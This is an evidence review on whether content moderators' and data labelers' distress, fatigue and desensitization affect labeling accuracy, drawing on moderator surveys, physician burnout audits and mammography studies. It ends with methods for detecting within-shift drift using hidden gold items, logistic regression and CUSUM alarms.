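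Workers checked answers about 25% faster with practice, and their writing became slightly more repetitive. About 7% of those who wrote descriptions fell back on stock sentences that were true of almost any picture. Accuracy scores did not reflect this shortcut, since a bland description can still be correct.

The averages leave out most of the people who started. Only 657 of the 2,674 workers who wrote descriptions reached 100 tasks, and only 177 of the 3,913 who checked answers did. In an experiment in the same paper, Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to different standards for having their work accepted, and let some of them see their own score. Accuracy was about the same in every group, at 93% to 95%. But of the 267 workers who saw their score and had to stay above 96%, 200 stopped once they fell below it. This suggests that accuracy can look steady among the workers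 who remain because those doing badly have left.

Workers on Mechanical Turk can also stop whenever they feel tired, which Hata and colleagues offer as a reason for the stability, but a moderator with a quota and a ten-hour shift can't. Because the study tracked each worker from first task to last, often over weeks, it could miss a shorter cycle, such as accuracy that dips every evening and recovers by morning. Averages can also hide declines in individual workers. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine labelers of simple photographs who lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the two halves of a session, although they had passed the attention checks.

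The results are good evidence that people who choose their own hours can do monotonous work for months without ruining their accuracy. Because the pictures showed things like zebras and sailboats, the results provide little evidence about how months of upsetting work affect accuracy.

### Labeling the same item twice

Showing a labeler the same item again later gives a cleaner comparison, because the item can't have become milder. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), people who labeled hate speech in English and German more than once agreed with their own earlier labels significantly less often than dataset builders usually assume.

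Changing the language did not make the labels even less stable, although the researchers had expected it to because offensive phrases tend to feel weaker in a second language. This weakly suggests that hate-speech labels depend less on the emotional force of the words than one might think, but a difference is hard to detect when people are already inconsistent.

A labeler can be inconsistent without drifting in one direction. Someone who changes their mind about a fifth of the items may still flag the same number overall, if as many items switch from "hateful" to "acceptable" as the other way. Self-agreement therefore shows how much labels vary even without a trend, but low self-agreement doesn't show that fatigue or numbness pushed the labels in one direction. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers should report self-agreement alongside agreement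 between people.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used repeats to look for drift directly. Two of the researchers read 1,000 sentences containing "rather than," most from recent computer science papers, and marked each use as annoying or legitimate. In each of two batches, 40 sentences from early in a person's sequence were disguised and shown again later, for a total of 80 repeats per person.

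One labeler gave the same answer on 76% of the repeats and the other on 84%. Most changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure." The first labeler switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, and the second switched to it twice and never away. The labelers were therefore often inconsistent but showed little drift.

The second labeler found 5.6% of uses of the phrase in recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labeled on another day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the change happened between sessions, though combining the batches would have made it look gradual. The first labeler felt increasingly irritated by the phrase, but their overall rate did not rise steadily. Labelers' impressions of how their judgment is changing may therefore be unreliable.

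With only eighty repeats, the net change in the first labeler's "annoying" labels has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 percentage points, so a shift as small as the one Beck and colleagues found could have gone unnoticed. The labelers were also researchers who cared about the result, and irritating phrases are much milder than threats or photographs of abuse.

### How the changes compare

The studies measured different things, so their results do not convert into a single scale.

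| Study | Material | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Hateful and offensive tweets | 50 tweets | 2.8 points fewer hate-speech labels, 4.5 fewer offensive-language labels |
| Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran | Hate speech | Repeated labeling | Low agreement with own earlier labels |
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | General tweets, labeled for sentiment | Ten weeks | Pairs agree on 68% of tweets, down from 94% |
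| Hata and colleagues | Everyday images | 3 to 9 months | Accuracy between 1.3 points lower and 0.9 points higher |
| Zamaraeva and colleagues | Sentences from research papers | Two batches | Same answer on 76% and 84% of repeats, little drift |

Only the first two involved harmful material, and in both it was text. None of the five measured the labelers' distress. The largest change occurred among students labeling sentiment, but deadlines or conferring may explain much of it, so it is not a reliable estimate of the effect of disturbing content. Comparable records for harmful content are so scarce that Mou and colleagues had to invent the changes when they wanted to test their software on a hate-speech labeler whose accuracy changes over time.

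The shift that Beck and colleagues found is modest even if it is real. The drop is 2.8 points at the end of the batch and about half that when averaged over all 50 tweets. Ordinary inconsistency seems much larger, since 16% to 24% of the labels changed when items were repeated in Zamaraeva and colleagues' study. But inconsistency does less harm to a dataset, because many random changes cancel out when several people label each item and the majority decides. A majority vote cannot remove a shift that all the labelers share, and in Beck and colleagues' data all 15 people reached each tweet at the same point in the batch.

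## What working moderators report

Many working moderators report serious distress in surveys, though nobody asked the labelers in those datasets how the work affected them. The surveys did not include audits of the moderators' decisions, so the evidence about accuracy comes mostly from interviews and from watching a few moderators at work.

### How many are distressed

Several surveys use the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about the past week on subjects such as anxiety, trauma and day-to-day functioning. Each answer scores from 0 to 4. A total of 11 or more falls in the clinical range, and 25 or more counts as severe distress.

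Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) recruited moderators through professional networks and social media for *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. Of the 213 who started the anonymous survey, 188 completed the CORE-10. About 53% of those 188 scored in the clinical range, and 35% had moderate to severe distress.

An open invitation may attract the moderators whom the job has hurt most, so Ruth Spence and Jeffrey DeMarco repeated the survey inside one international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that about 80% of the company's roughly 200 moderators took part, and 24% of the participants had moderate to severe distress. The company may still be unusual, since half of the 89 moderators who had moved there from customer support said the change had improved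 their wellbeing. Nobody else can check the results because the company doesn't want the data shared.

In both surveys, moderators who saw distressing material every day were more distressed than those who rarely saw it. The researchers call this a dose-response effect, but in the company's figures the increase appears almost entirely at daily exposure. Moderators with daily exposure scored 4.7 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw distressing material less than monthly, and 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly, so the two less exposed groups differed by only 0.2 points. Moderators also estimated their own exposure, which may have skewed the results, since distressed moderators may remember more of it and those who have become numb may no longer count a beating as distressing.

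In the 2024 survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for three working conditions: whether moderators talked to colleagues about upsetting material, whether they heard how their work helped users, and whether they felt bad about taking breaks. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues conclude that a good workplace protects moderators from the effects of the content. But moderators who see the worst content may also tend to have the worst workplaces, and the workplaces may cause much of the distress. The analysis can't separate these explanations because the researchers adjusted for working conditions but did not test whether exposure does less harm where support is good.

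The highest rates of distress come from Africa. For *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026), Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators, nearly all of whom had worked on Meta's platforms or TikTok. The research team, which included former moderators, recruited through moderators' online groups. The average CORE-10 score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 at the company that Spence and DeMarco studied, and 55% of respondents had "moderate-to-severe" or severe distress.

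That 55% isn't comparable with the other surveys' percentages, because Abdelkadir and colleagues counted only scores from about 20 upward, while Spence and DeMarco's category seems to begin at 15. With the "moderate" band included, the figure for TikTok's current moderators in the African survey would be 64%, compared with 24% at the entertainment company. Part of the difference may come from working conditions. Besides the content, the African moderators blamed low pay, expired work permits that left them afraid of the police, and counselors who told managers what they heard.

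### What the questionnaires can miss

Researchers disagree on how to measure this distress and on what level is normal. Spence and DeMarco compare their moderators' average of 10.7 with a general-population average of 4.7, which makes the moderators seem much more distressed than most people. Abdelkadir and colleagues give the general-population average as 9.9. By that standard, the moderators at the entertainment company were only slightly more distressed than average.

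Gonzalez and Matias (2024), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, examined 143 papers that tested psychological questionnaires in related occupations. They found 12 questionnaires that researchers could adapt to content review, but testing had serious gaps in the regions where much of that work takes place. People in different countries may also answer the same question differently. Spence and DeMarco suggest that norms of emotional restraint may have led their mostly Asian sample to underreport distress, which would exaggerate the gap with Africa.

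Some questionnaires also fit the job poorly. The Professional Quality of Life scale, which the outsourcing company TaskUs gives its moderators, asks whether "helping" people has put them on edge. A moderator who deletes videos and never meets a victim may not see the job as helping anyone. Gonzalez and Matias point out that people who evaluate AI systems may have no real victim to help, and may not even know that the material is generated. They also note that changes can build up too slowly for reviewers to notice. A questionnaire can't detect changes that the respondent hasn't noticed.

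### The people who leave

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the same 311 moderators at TaskUs after about two, eight and fourteen months in the job. The company, which also employed the researchers, offered the moderators a resilience program during paid hours, with exercises in skills such as calming the nervous system.

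Average scores for secondary traumatic stress barely changed, from 21.1 to 21.5 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, where 22 or less counts as low. Burnout rose by 1.2 points between the first and last surveys, and satisfaction from helping others fell by 1.6. The study had no control group because Savio and colleagues consider it unethical to deny some moderators the program. The stable scores may mean that the program works, or that people who pass TaskUs's psychological hiring test and stay for several months cope well without it.

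Everyone in the study had stayed long enough to answer the second survey, so the data leave out anyone who quit in the first few months. Only 131 of the 311 answered the third. Some of the other 180 had joined too late to reach it, and Savio and colleagues don't know how many of the rest left the company. The published averages imply that the 180 already had higher burnout scores at the second survey, at 19.4 compared with 17.7 for the 131 who answered the third.

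De Villa, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener*, found that TaskUs moderators in the Philippines reported less secondary traumatic stress the longer they had worked there. The longer-serving moderators might have adapted or become numb, or the most stressed might have quit. Spence and colleagues (2024) found no link between time in the job and distress in their survey, and they also asked whether the most distressed moderators had quit.

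In the African survey, the 34 people who had left TikTok moderation scored 21.1 on the CORE-10, compared with 17.2 for the 44 who still did it. Abdelkadir and colleagues read this as evidence of lasting harm, and interviewees told them that the effects became more severe after they left. But distressed people may be more likely to leave, and unemployment is distressing too. In the researchers' statistical model, current moderators scored 3.7 points lower than former moderators without another job, and former moderators who had found other work scored 4.1 points lower than those without any. Former moderators with new jobs were therefore about as distressed as current moderators.

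### Numbness, suspicion and haste

In the interviews, moderators describe changes that could affect their decisions. Samuel, who used to moderate for Meta, said of the content that "seeing all these things becomes normal to you." Nathan, another former Meta moderator, described seeing a car crash as "just funny, it's not real," and called this a coping mechanism. Mahdi, a former TikTok moderator, described becoming "another self" at work. (All three names are pseudonyms.)

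The interviews don't show whether detachment like this helps or harms labeling, because the researchers asked about mental health and did not compare the moderators' decisions with the policy.

Other moderators became more alert to danger. *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) reports that some had intrusive mental images of child sexual abuse, often set off by seeing children. Some avoided children or became watchful and distrustful around them. A moderator who brings that suspicion to work might flag an innocent family photo, while a numb one would be more likely to miss something harmful.

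Avoidance is hard to detect, partly because some moderators have few ways to avoid an item. According to Abdelkadir and colleagues, moderators in African offices can't skip an item even if it is too graphic, and some work at twice the normal speed to get through their videos. A reviewer who speeds up a video to meet a quota would miss the same details as one who does it to get past the worst part, and an auditor couldn't tell the two apart.

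Some moderators use drugs or alcohol to get through the work. In the African survey, 28% were still taking drugs or medication for their mental health. The question didn't separate drugs from medication, so the figure doesn't show how many moderators worked while intoxicated. *Content moderator coping strategies*, by Spence, Martellozzo and DeMarco (2024), found that moderators who drank and smoked more had more symptoms, while those with support from colleagues had fewer. Spence and DeMarco later found a similar pattern for avoidant coping in general, but their questionnaire asked about habits such as denial and substance use, not about looking away from the screen.

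The clearest complaint about accuracy in the African interviews concerned a tool that turns parts of an image gray, which is meant to protect moderators. Zeyneb, a former TikTok moderator, said that people who use it miss violations and then fail on accuracy. Her account fits the accuracy losses Das and colleagues measured when workers couldn't remove a blur.

### The quickest decision

The best evidence of how moderators make mistakes comes from India and concerns time pressure. For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 commercial moderators and watched some of them work by screen share. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), moderators in the study routinely had to review about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift. Without breaks, that leaves about 19 seconds per item.

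*Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), an article about the study, describes a 28-year-old audio moderator who saved time by avoiding slow procedures. On her platform, removing a post or ending a live stream took two steps, while "de-ranking" content (making it less visible) took four. She skipped content that other people or software had flagged for de-ranking. Such content, including impersonations, often stayed up until another moderator dealt with it.

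Another moderator's software highlighted suspicious words in yellow. Her supervisor had told her to make sure none of them remained on a profile, and the researchers watched her remove them without considering the context.

The first shortcut leaves material more visible than it should be, and the second removes harmless text. Neither moderator had necessarily changed her standard for what breaks the rules. If the platform had made de-ranking a two-step process, the first moderator's errors might have disappeared without any change in her judgment. But an auditor could take her skipped items as a sign that she had become more lenient.

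The shortcuts also became habits. Moderators condensed long guidelines into short lists of "dos and don'ts" that covered the clearest violations. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that the decisions were "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven." A moderator who aims for a plausible decision may treat two nearly identical posts differently, and a supervisor may accept both decisions.

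Other accounts also describe unclear items as more troublesome than gruesome ones. TaskUs reports that moderators found changes in procedure and unexpected content more overwhelming than graphic material. They worried that rushing through less severe items that needed interpretation could lower their accuracy scores. Some preferred graphic content because it was easier to classify. TaskUs has an interest in playing down the harm from graphic content, but clumsy procedures also reflect badly on it.

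Kataria (2026), in *Commercial Content Moderation (CCM)*, a doctoral thesis from the Indian Institute of Management Indore, also concludes from interviews, focus groups and observation that complex or unfamiliar content overloaded moderators and worsened their performance. Moderators got used to simple but disturbing content and performed steadily on it. Kataria, who works for the outsourcing company Wipro, argues that this habituation saves mental effort. If so, numbness could protect accuracy on obvious items, though not necessarily on ambiguous ones.

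Pace may not matter as much as these accounts suggest. Moderators know their quotas and can see the clock, so they will mention time pressure first. A slow change in what they consider severe is much harder to notice. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' repeated-labeling study, one labeler's growing irritation did not show up as a steady rise in labels. The interviews show that time pressure leads to errors, but they can't rule out that distress does too.

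### Matching distress with accuracy

To settle whether distressed moderators make more errors, researchers would need each moderator's distress score and an audit of the same moderator's decisions, as they have for burnout and errors among doctors. No published study appears to have matched the two. TaskUs tells its clients that psychological strain lowers performance and makes moderators leave sooner. The company surveys its moderators every six months and has linked their answers to their hiring tests, but de Villa and colleagues leave performance measures to future research. The closest result is probably from Spence and DeMarco's survey, in which a third of moderators said the company's wellbeing service had made them more productive. These moderators were judging their own productivity, and they may have meant that they worked faster rather than more accurately.

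Even a company with both sets of data could easily misread them. Suppose that calm moderators average 96% accuracy and distressed moderators 94%, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each group. If the employer keeps only people who score at least 95%, a common target, it keeps about 69% of the calm moderators and 31% of the distressed ones. Those who remain average 97.0% and 96.3%. The difference shrinks from 2 points to 0.7 because only the most accurate distressed moderators passed. Researchers who studied the remaining staff might find no significant difference and conclude that distress doesn't affect accuracy.

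Working conditions can also make distress seem to reduce accuracy when it has no effect. In a hypothetical example, two queues have 100 moderators each. One queue is fast and has confusing rules, so half of its moderators are distressed, and everyone in the queue is right 88% of the time. The other is slower and has clearer rules, so 20% are distressed, and everyone is right 94% of the time. Across both queues, distressed moderators average 89.7% accuracy and calm ones 91.7%. This two-point gap exists only because a larger share of the distressed moderators than of the calm ones work in the fast queue.

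Unclear rules could have the same effect as a fast pace. According to *Invisible workers, hidden dangers*, platforms change their policies often, sometimes without warning, and many moderators judge posts that are not in their native language. A moderator who keeps failing audits on such posts will be less accurate and probably more upset, regardless of what the posts contain.

Errors can also cause distress. According to Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of a labor report, employers discipline moderators by withholding bonuses, which can make up as much as 70% of their pay. Someone who loses most of a month's income after a bad audit will score higher on the next distress questionnaire. A company that compared audit scores with distress scores might then conclude that distress from the content caused the errors, even though the errors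 came first.

Following the same moderators over time would remove much of this confusion. Researchers could compare each person's accuracy after a distressing month with their accuracy after a calmer one, using audits done after the questionnaire and controlling for the queue and the pace. They would also need to keep the earlier scores of people who quit or lose their jobs.

Moderators would also have to trust the researchers. Abdelkadir and colleagues' interviewees stopped confiding in company counselors because information reached managers, and 31% of the moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey had at least some concern about the confidentiality of their wellbeing service. TaskUs promised participants that their answers would not affect their performance ratings. If moderators suspected that admitting distress could cost them a bonus, the most distressed would have the strongest reason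 to hide it, and the data would show unexplained mistakes by people who appeared untroubled. A university could reduce that risk by holding both sets of records and giving the employer only group averages.

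## Evidence from other jobs

Researchers in hospitals have compared doctors' distress with audits of the same doctors' work. Evidence about fatigue comes from hospital and airport staff who search long queues of images for rare targets. Few of these workers see violent or sexual material, but police staff who grade images of child sexual abuse do, and one research team has measured how often their grades agree.

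### Errors that doctors report and errors that auditors find

*Associations of physician burnout with career engagement and quality of patient care* (Hodkinson, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) pooled 170 studies of burnout among doctors. In the 35 studies covering patient-safety incidents, such as prescribing errors, burned-out doctors had about twice the odds of being involved in one (odds ratio 2.04). The results varied so much between studies that a new study could plausibly find an odds ratio anywhere from 0.71 to 5.81.

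In about four out of five studies of safety incidents, doctors reported their own incidents. Burnout includes a reduced sense of accomplishment, so burned-out doctors may remember more of their mistakes, or count as a mistake something a colleague would not. Hodkinson and colleagues couldn't check for this because too few studies used audits.

An earlier, widely cited meta-analysis doesn't settle the question either, because it was retracted. According to Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal retracts well-publicized paper linking doctor burnout to patient safety* (2020), the journal withdrew it after a university panel found no intentional fabrication but enough flaws in the review process to make further errors likely. Maria Panagioti, the retracted paper's first author, also worked on the 2022 analysis. For that analysis, the team asked the researchers behind all 170 studies to check the extracted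 data, and about half confirmed it.

Fahrenkopf, Sectish and colleagues (2008), in *Rates of medication errors among depressed and burnt out residents*, compared the same people's self-reports with audits of their work. They gave questionnaires on depression and burnout to 123 residents (doctors in training) at three American children's hospitals. At two of the hospitals, trained staff checked the wards' medication orders for errors, such as a missing dosing schedule or an order on the wrong patient's form. The staff didn't know which residents were depressed or burned out.

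Burned-out residents reported an average of 2.3 errors over the previous month, compared with 1.0 for the others. The audit found no such gap, with burned-out residents making 0.45 errors a month and the others 0.53. It did find that depressed residents made 1.55 errors a month, compared with 0.25 for those who weren't depressed.

Both audit results rest on only 45 errors. Given the confidence intervals, burned-out residents' true error rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the others' rate to nearly three times that rate, so the audit doesn't rule out the doubling that doctors report. One resident, who was both depressed and burned out, made 11 of the 45 errors. Depressed residents made about five times as many errors per person as the others when that resident was included, and about three times as many when that resident was excluded, a difference that Fahrenkopf and colleagues still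 found significant.

*Burnout, depression, and medication errors among family physicians* (2025), a more recent audit, found almost no effect. Abd Elsadek, Kassem and colleagues had two pharmacists check 50 prescriptions from each of 118 family doctors in Alexandria, Egypt. Burned-out doctors made 1.09 times as many errors as the others (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.27), and doctors with depressive symptoms made 1.03 times as many (0.87 to 1.21). These estimates are much more precise because the pharmacists found 6,543 errors in 14,121 prescribed medications. But the doctors made 46 errors per 100 medications, and more than half were wrong doses or frequencies, which suggests gaps in knowledge or habits that calmer doctors would share. Distress might matter more among people who rarely make errors.

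Abd Elsadek and colleagues also cite a study of 7,395 American surgical residents. Those with burnout were three times as likely to report having made a harmful error, but their patients did no worse after surgery.

In *Burnout and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence behind eight reviews. In the largest review, only 4 of 85 studies used recorded outcomes such as deaths or infections. Two of the four linked burnout to worse outcomes and two found no link. In another study, intensive care units with more exhausted staff had higher mortality, after adjusting for expected deaths. Understaffing could cause both the exhaustion and the deaths, just as a fast queue with confusing rules could make moderators both distressed and inaccurate.

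The evidence on depression is somewhat stronger but also conflicts. The review *Healthcare Staff Wellbeing, Burnout, and Patient Safety* describes a second study with audited charts in which depression, but not burnout, predicted errors. *Association Between Physician Depressive Symptoms and Medical Errors* (Pereira-Lima, Mata and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies that followed doctors over time. Doctors with depressive symptoms were 1.62 times as likely to report a later error, and doctors who reported an error were 1.67 times as likely to have depressive symptoms later. All the studies relied on self-reported errors except the audit by Fahrenkopf and colleagues.

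Burnout may also change doctors' decisions without causing more slips. *Association of strong opioids and antibiotics prescribing with GP burnout* linked a survey of family doctors to patient records and found that burnout was associated with overprescribing both kinds of drug. In an Israeli study cited in *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes*, burned-out family doctors referred more patients for scans and specialist care. A prescription or referral may be the quickest way to end a difficult consultation, similar to the shortcuts the Indian moderators took.

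The gap between self-reports and audits applies most directly to labeling. If burned-out doctors overestimate their errors, then moderators' accounts of their own mistakes, or of how much a wellness program improved their work, can't replace an audit. The size of the effect applies less well, because doctors train for years and their burnout needn't come from looking at disturbing material. The audits also mostly counted incomplete or wrong orders, which are closer to lapses than to changes in what someone considers severe.

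### Reading mammograms for hours

Mammogram readers work at a pace closer to a moderator's. In England they take a median of 36 seconds per woman, and screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. Two readers examine each woman's images, normally working through a batch in the same order. If readers get worse toward the end of a batch, both are at their worst on the same women. The protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* proposed having the second reader work backward, so that the two would be at their best on different women. Forty-six screening centers tested this for a year, randomizing the batches of over a million women. Results published in 2016 showed that reversing the order did not increase cancer detection.

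The trial is weaker evidence against an effect of fatigue than its size suggests. Suppose a fresh reader misses 10% of cancers and a tired one misses 20%, their errors are independent, and a cancer goes undetected only if both miss it. When they read in the same order, both miss 1% of cancers early in the batch and 4% late in the batch, an average of 2.5%. When one reads in reverse order, every cancer gets one fresh reader and one tired one, and both miss 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. So even if fatigue doubled each reader's misses, reversing one reader's order would find only one more cancer in every 200. That is about 27 cancers in the half of the trial with reversed batches, and chance could easily make the two halves differ by 100.

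For a more direct test, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's time stamps to track 360 readers through up to 200 women's mammograms after a break of at least 20 minutes. Readers called back 4.66% of women for further tests at the start and 3.24% by the 200th, and average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55. Cancer detection didn't change significantly. The researchers conclude that overall accuracy improved with time on task because readers raised fewer false alarms.

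These results are still compatible with a small loss of detection. The odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women, which compounds to a fall of about 4% by the hundredth woman, with a confidence interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists found a statistically significant fall of 5% over the first 100 women, so the two countries may not differ.

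A change in criterion could explain both results. The English readers' false alarm rate among women without cancer was 4.7% for the first 30 women of a working day and 3.5% from the 91st woman on. If d′ stays the same, this implies c rose by about 0.14. A reader who at first caught 80% of cancers would then catch about 76%, a relative loss of 5%. The rise in c is close to the 0.1 that would explain the decline in flags over Beck and colleagues' 50 tweets.

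English rules require these readers to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so they were not simply learning that cancer is rare when they became more reluctant to call women back as each session went on. A 20-minute break partly reversed the change, and a night away reversed more of it. An experienced moderator's criterion for flagging a post may therefore also rise during every shift, even if the mix of items stays the same. Moderators would then flag more posts after a break, but they would not necessarily be better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones.

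The two readers in the mammography trial saw the same women in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. Milder cases late in the batch therefore can't explain the change, though they might in the tweet data.

Moderators lack several advantages that mammogram readers have. Readers choose when to rest and can spend longer on a difficult image, while many moderators must meet a quota. Follow-up tests eventually show whether a recalled woman has cancer, but no test can show whether a joke was harassment. A rise in criterion may also do more harm in moderation. Readers could drop many weak suspicions and miss few cancers, whereas a moderator whose queue is full of borderline threats could miss many of them by becoming slightly less willing to flag.

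### Shift length at the airport

European rules require airport baggage screeners to take a break from the X-ray screen every 20 to 30 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe an airport study that compared the usual 20-minute stint with stints of up to 60 minutes that screeners could end when they chose. Screeners in both groups caught similar shares of the fake weapons that software added to the images. The study had only 22 screeners, so it could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation. Detection declined over time when bags arrived quickly, which fits the Indian moderators' complaints about pace better than a fixed limit on hours.

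Screeners also get feedback that labelers usually lack. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the fake weapons make targets less rare and give screeners feedback on their performance. Both could help screeners stay attentive. The airport result therefore doesn't show that a moderator who isn't told about their misses could work for an hour without losing accuracy.

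### Police staff who grade images of child abuse

Police staff who decide whether images are illegal do the work closest to moderation in subject matter. In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues (2017) asked five women to decide whether images seized in one British case were indecent images of children. One had analyzed such images for a national police unit, and the other four worked for a police force but didn't grade images in their current jobs. Each pair of women judged between 1,212 and 2,233 of the same images.

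Pairs agreed on 87% to 95% of the images, but most images were legal, so much of this agreement was on easy cases. Kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. Both members of a pair called an image illegal in only 30% to 60% of the cases where at least one did. Of the images that all five women judged, 112 were called illegal by at least one woman and 39 by all five.

The disagreements were mostly about teenagers' ages and ambiguous photographs, such as possibly innocent family pictures. The women found obvious abuse easy to classify, and one said "you can just whizz through those." The agreement figures cover only whether an image was illegal, so they can't show whether such haste harms finer judgments, such as the severity category.

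Experience may not help much with the hardest cases. Kloess and colleagues cite a study in which medical experts, including pediatricians, were no better than laypeople at judging whether physically mature people in pornography were under 18. Kloess and colleagues don't identify the experienced analyst in their own agreement figures, so readers can't tell whether she judged differently from the others.

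The researchers also did not compare the women's distress with their labels to test whether strain changed their decisions. All four police employees used the monthly counseling on offer. One felt she was marking more images as illegal than she had the time before, because leaving out a borderline one seemed a disservice to the child. This is only one person's impression, but it describes a shift toward strictness, the opposite of what desensitization would predict.

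The women had no time limit and judged the images against a legal definition, yet pairs differed on 5% to 13% of them. Disagreement on this scale would make a small effect of distress hard to find. Moderators face similar ambiguity with far less time. A mistake by a police analyst can also affect a criminal sentence, which probably encourages more care than a bonus does.

### How large the effect could be

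The table gives each estimate as a ratio, where 1 means no difference. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, except in the first row, which shows the range a new study might find. The ratios and ranges in the second, fourth and sixth rows are calculated from the published rates, intervals or odds ratios.

| Comparison | Outcome | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned-out doctors and others (Hodkinson and colleagues) | Odds of a safety incident, mostly self-reported | 2.04 | 0.71–5.81 |
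| Burned-out residents and others (Fahrenkopf and colleagues) | Audited errors | 0.85 | 0.25–2.9 |
| Burned-out family doctors and others (Abd Elsadek and colleagues) | Audited errors | 1.09 | 0.94–1.27 |
| Depressed residents and others (Fahrenkopf and colleagues) | Audited errors | 6.2 | 1.9–20 |
| Family doctors with depressive symptoms and others (Abd Elsadek and colleagues) | Audited errors | 1.03 | 0.87–1.21 |
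| Hundredth mammogram and start of session (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues) | Cancers found | 0.96 | 0.89–1.02 |

For a labeler who normally gets 5% of items wrong, the Alexandria estimate for burnout would mean an error rate of about 5.5%, and the top of its range would mean 6.4%. None of the experiments with softened or blurred content could have detected a change that small. Long sessions would most likely have a modest effect too, with labelers catching about 5% fewer harmful items and raising fewer false alarms.

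The evidence on depression is consistent with anything from no effect to a several-fold increase in errors. This uncertainty matters because surveys find that many moderators have symptoms well beyond ordinary tiredness. In Fahrenkopf and colleagues' audit, one resident in a hundred made a quarter of all the errors. If errors are similarly concentrated among moderators, an employer who checks only a team's average accuracy may miss the few people who are struggling most.

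## Detecting drift within a session with gold items and timing data

To find the few labelers who are struggling, an employer has to track each person's accuracy through the shift. Gold items, whose correct answers are already known, make this possible. Many employers use them only to decide whom to keep, which requires a single overall score. Detecting drift is harder because the employer must compare parts of the same shift, and each part contains few gold items.

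Suppose a moderator labels 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, of which one in ten is harmful and one in twenty is a gold item. That gives 75 gold items per shift, or about nine an hour.

### Preparing the gold items

Experts create the gold items by labeling a random sample of the real queue under the written policy, working separately and then settling their disagreements. Because they come from the queue, the gold items look like ordinary ones. The employer sorts them into mild, borderline and severe and keeps the queue's proportions, so that the score reflects the actual work and no item stands out as unusually gruesome.

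Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) write in *All That Glitters is Gold* that gold items should be unambiguous, resemble the ordinary items, have a balanced mix of answers and rarely repeat. These requirements make gold items expensive. A balanced mix also conflicts with resembling the ordinary items when nine out of ten of those are harmless, and this conflict matters a great deal for detecting drift.

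The employer then hides the gold items by showing them on the same screen as everything else and not revealing the answers. Feedback can keep people attentive, but it can also change how much evidence they require before labeling an item harmful. A good way to space the gold items is to divide the shift into blocks of 20 items and put one gold item at a random position in each block. If every twentieth item were gold, labelers would eventually notice, and if the software picked positions purely by chance, some hours would have too few gold items.

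Each labeler should get the gold items in a different random order. Otherwise, errors on a few hard items near the end would look like fatigue. The same problem weakened Beck and colleagues' evidence from tweets.

The employer scores the harmful and harmless gold items separately, because a labeler who becomes more reluctant to flag can miss more harmful items without losing overall accuracy.

### Following accuracy through a shift

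The simplest estimate is the share of right answers among the last n gold items. If that share is p̂, a 95% confidence interval (the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual one when accuracy is high) runs between

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a labeler got 18 of the last 20 gold items right, their estimated accuracy is 90%, with an interval from 70% to 97%. Those 20 gold items are scattered among 400 items, so the estimate averages over more than two hours of work. An average over the whole shift reacts even more slowly. A labeler who gets the first 60 gold items right and then only five of the next ten still has an average of 93%.

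A regression uses all the gold items at once. Let P be the probability of a right answer and t the position in the shift, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b·t

A negative b means that accuracy falls during the shift. A fall from 95% to 90% gives b ≈ −0.75. The employer can add terms to the regression for the difficulty of each gold item or the time since the last break. If accuracy declines steadily, the regression needs about a quarter fewer gold items than a comparison of the first half of the shift with the second. But the regression fits a smooth trend, so it can miss a bad hour followed by a recovery.

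A running-sum alarm, or CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), is better at catching sudden drops. The employer picks a normal accuracy p₀ and a bad accuracy p₁, and after each gold item updates a score S:

new S = max(0, old S + w)

The term w is ln(p₁/p₀) after a right answer and ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] after a wrong one. With p₀ = 95% and p₁ = 80%, a right answer subtracts 0.17 and a wrong answer adds 1.39, about eight times as much. The score can therefore be simplified so that each error adds 8 points and each right answer subtracts 1, with a minimum of zero. An alarm set at 24 points is triggered by three errors in a row, or by four errors with no more than eight right answers in total between them.

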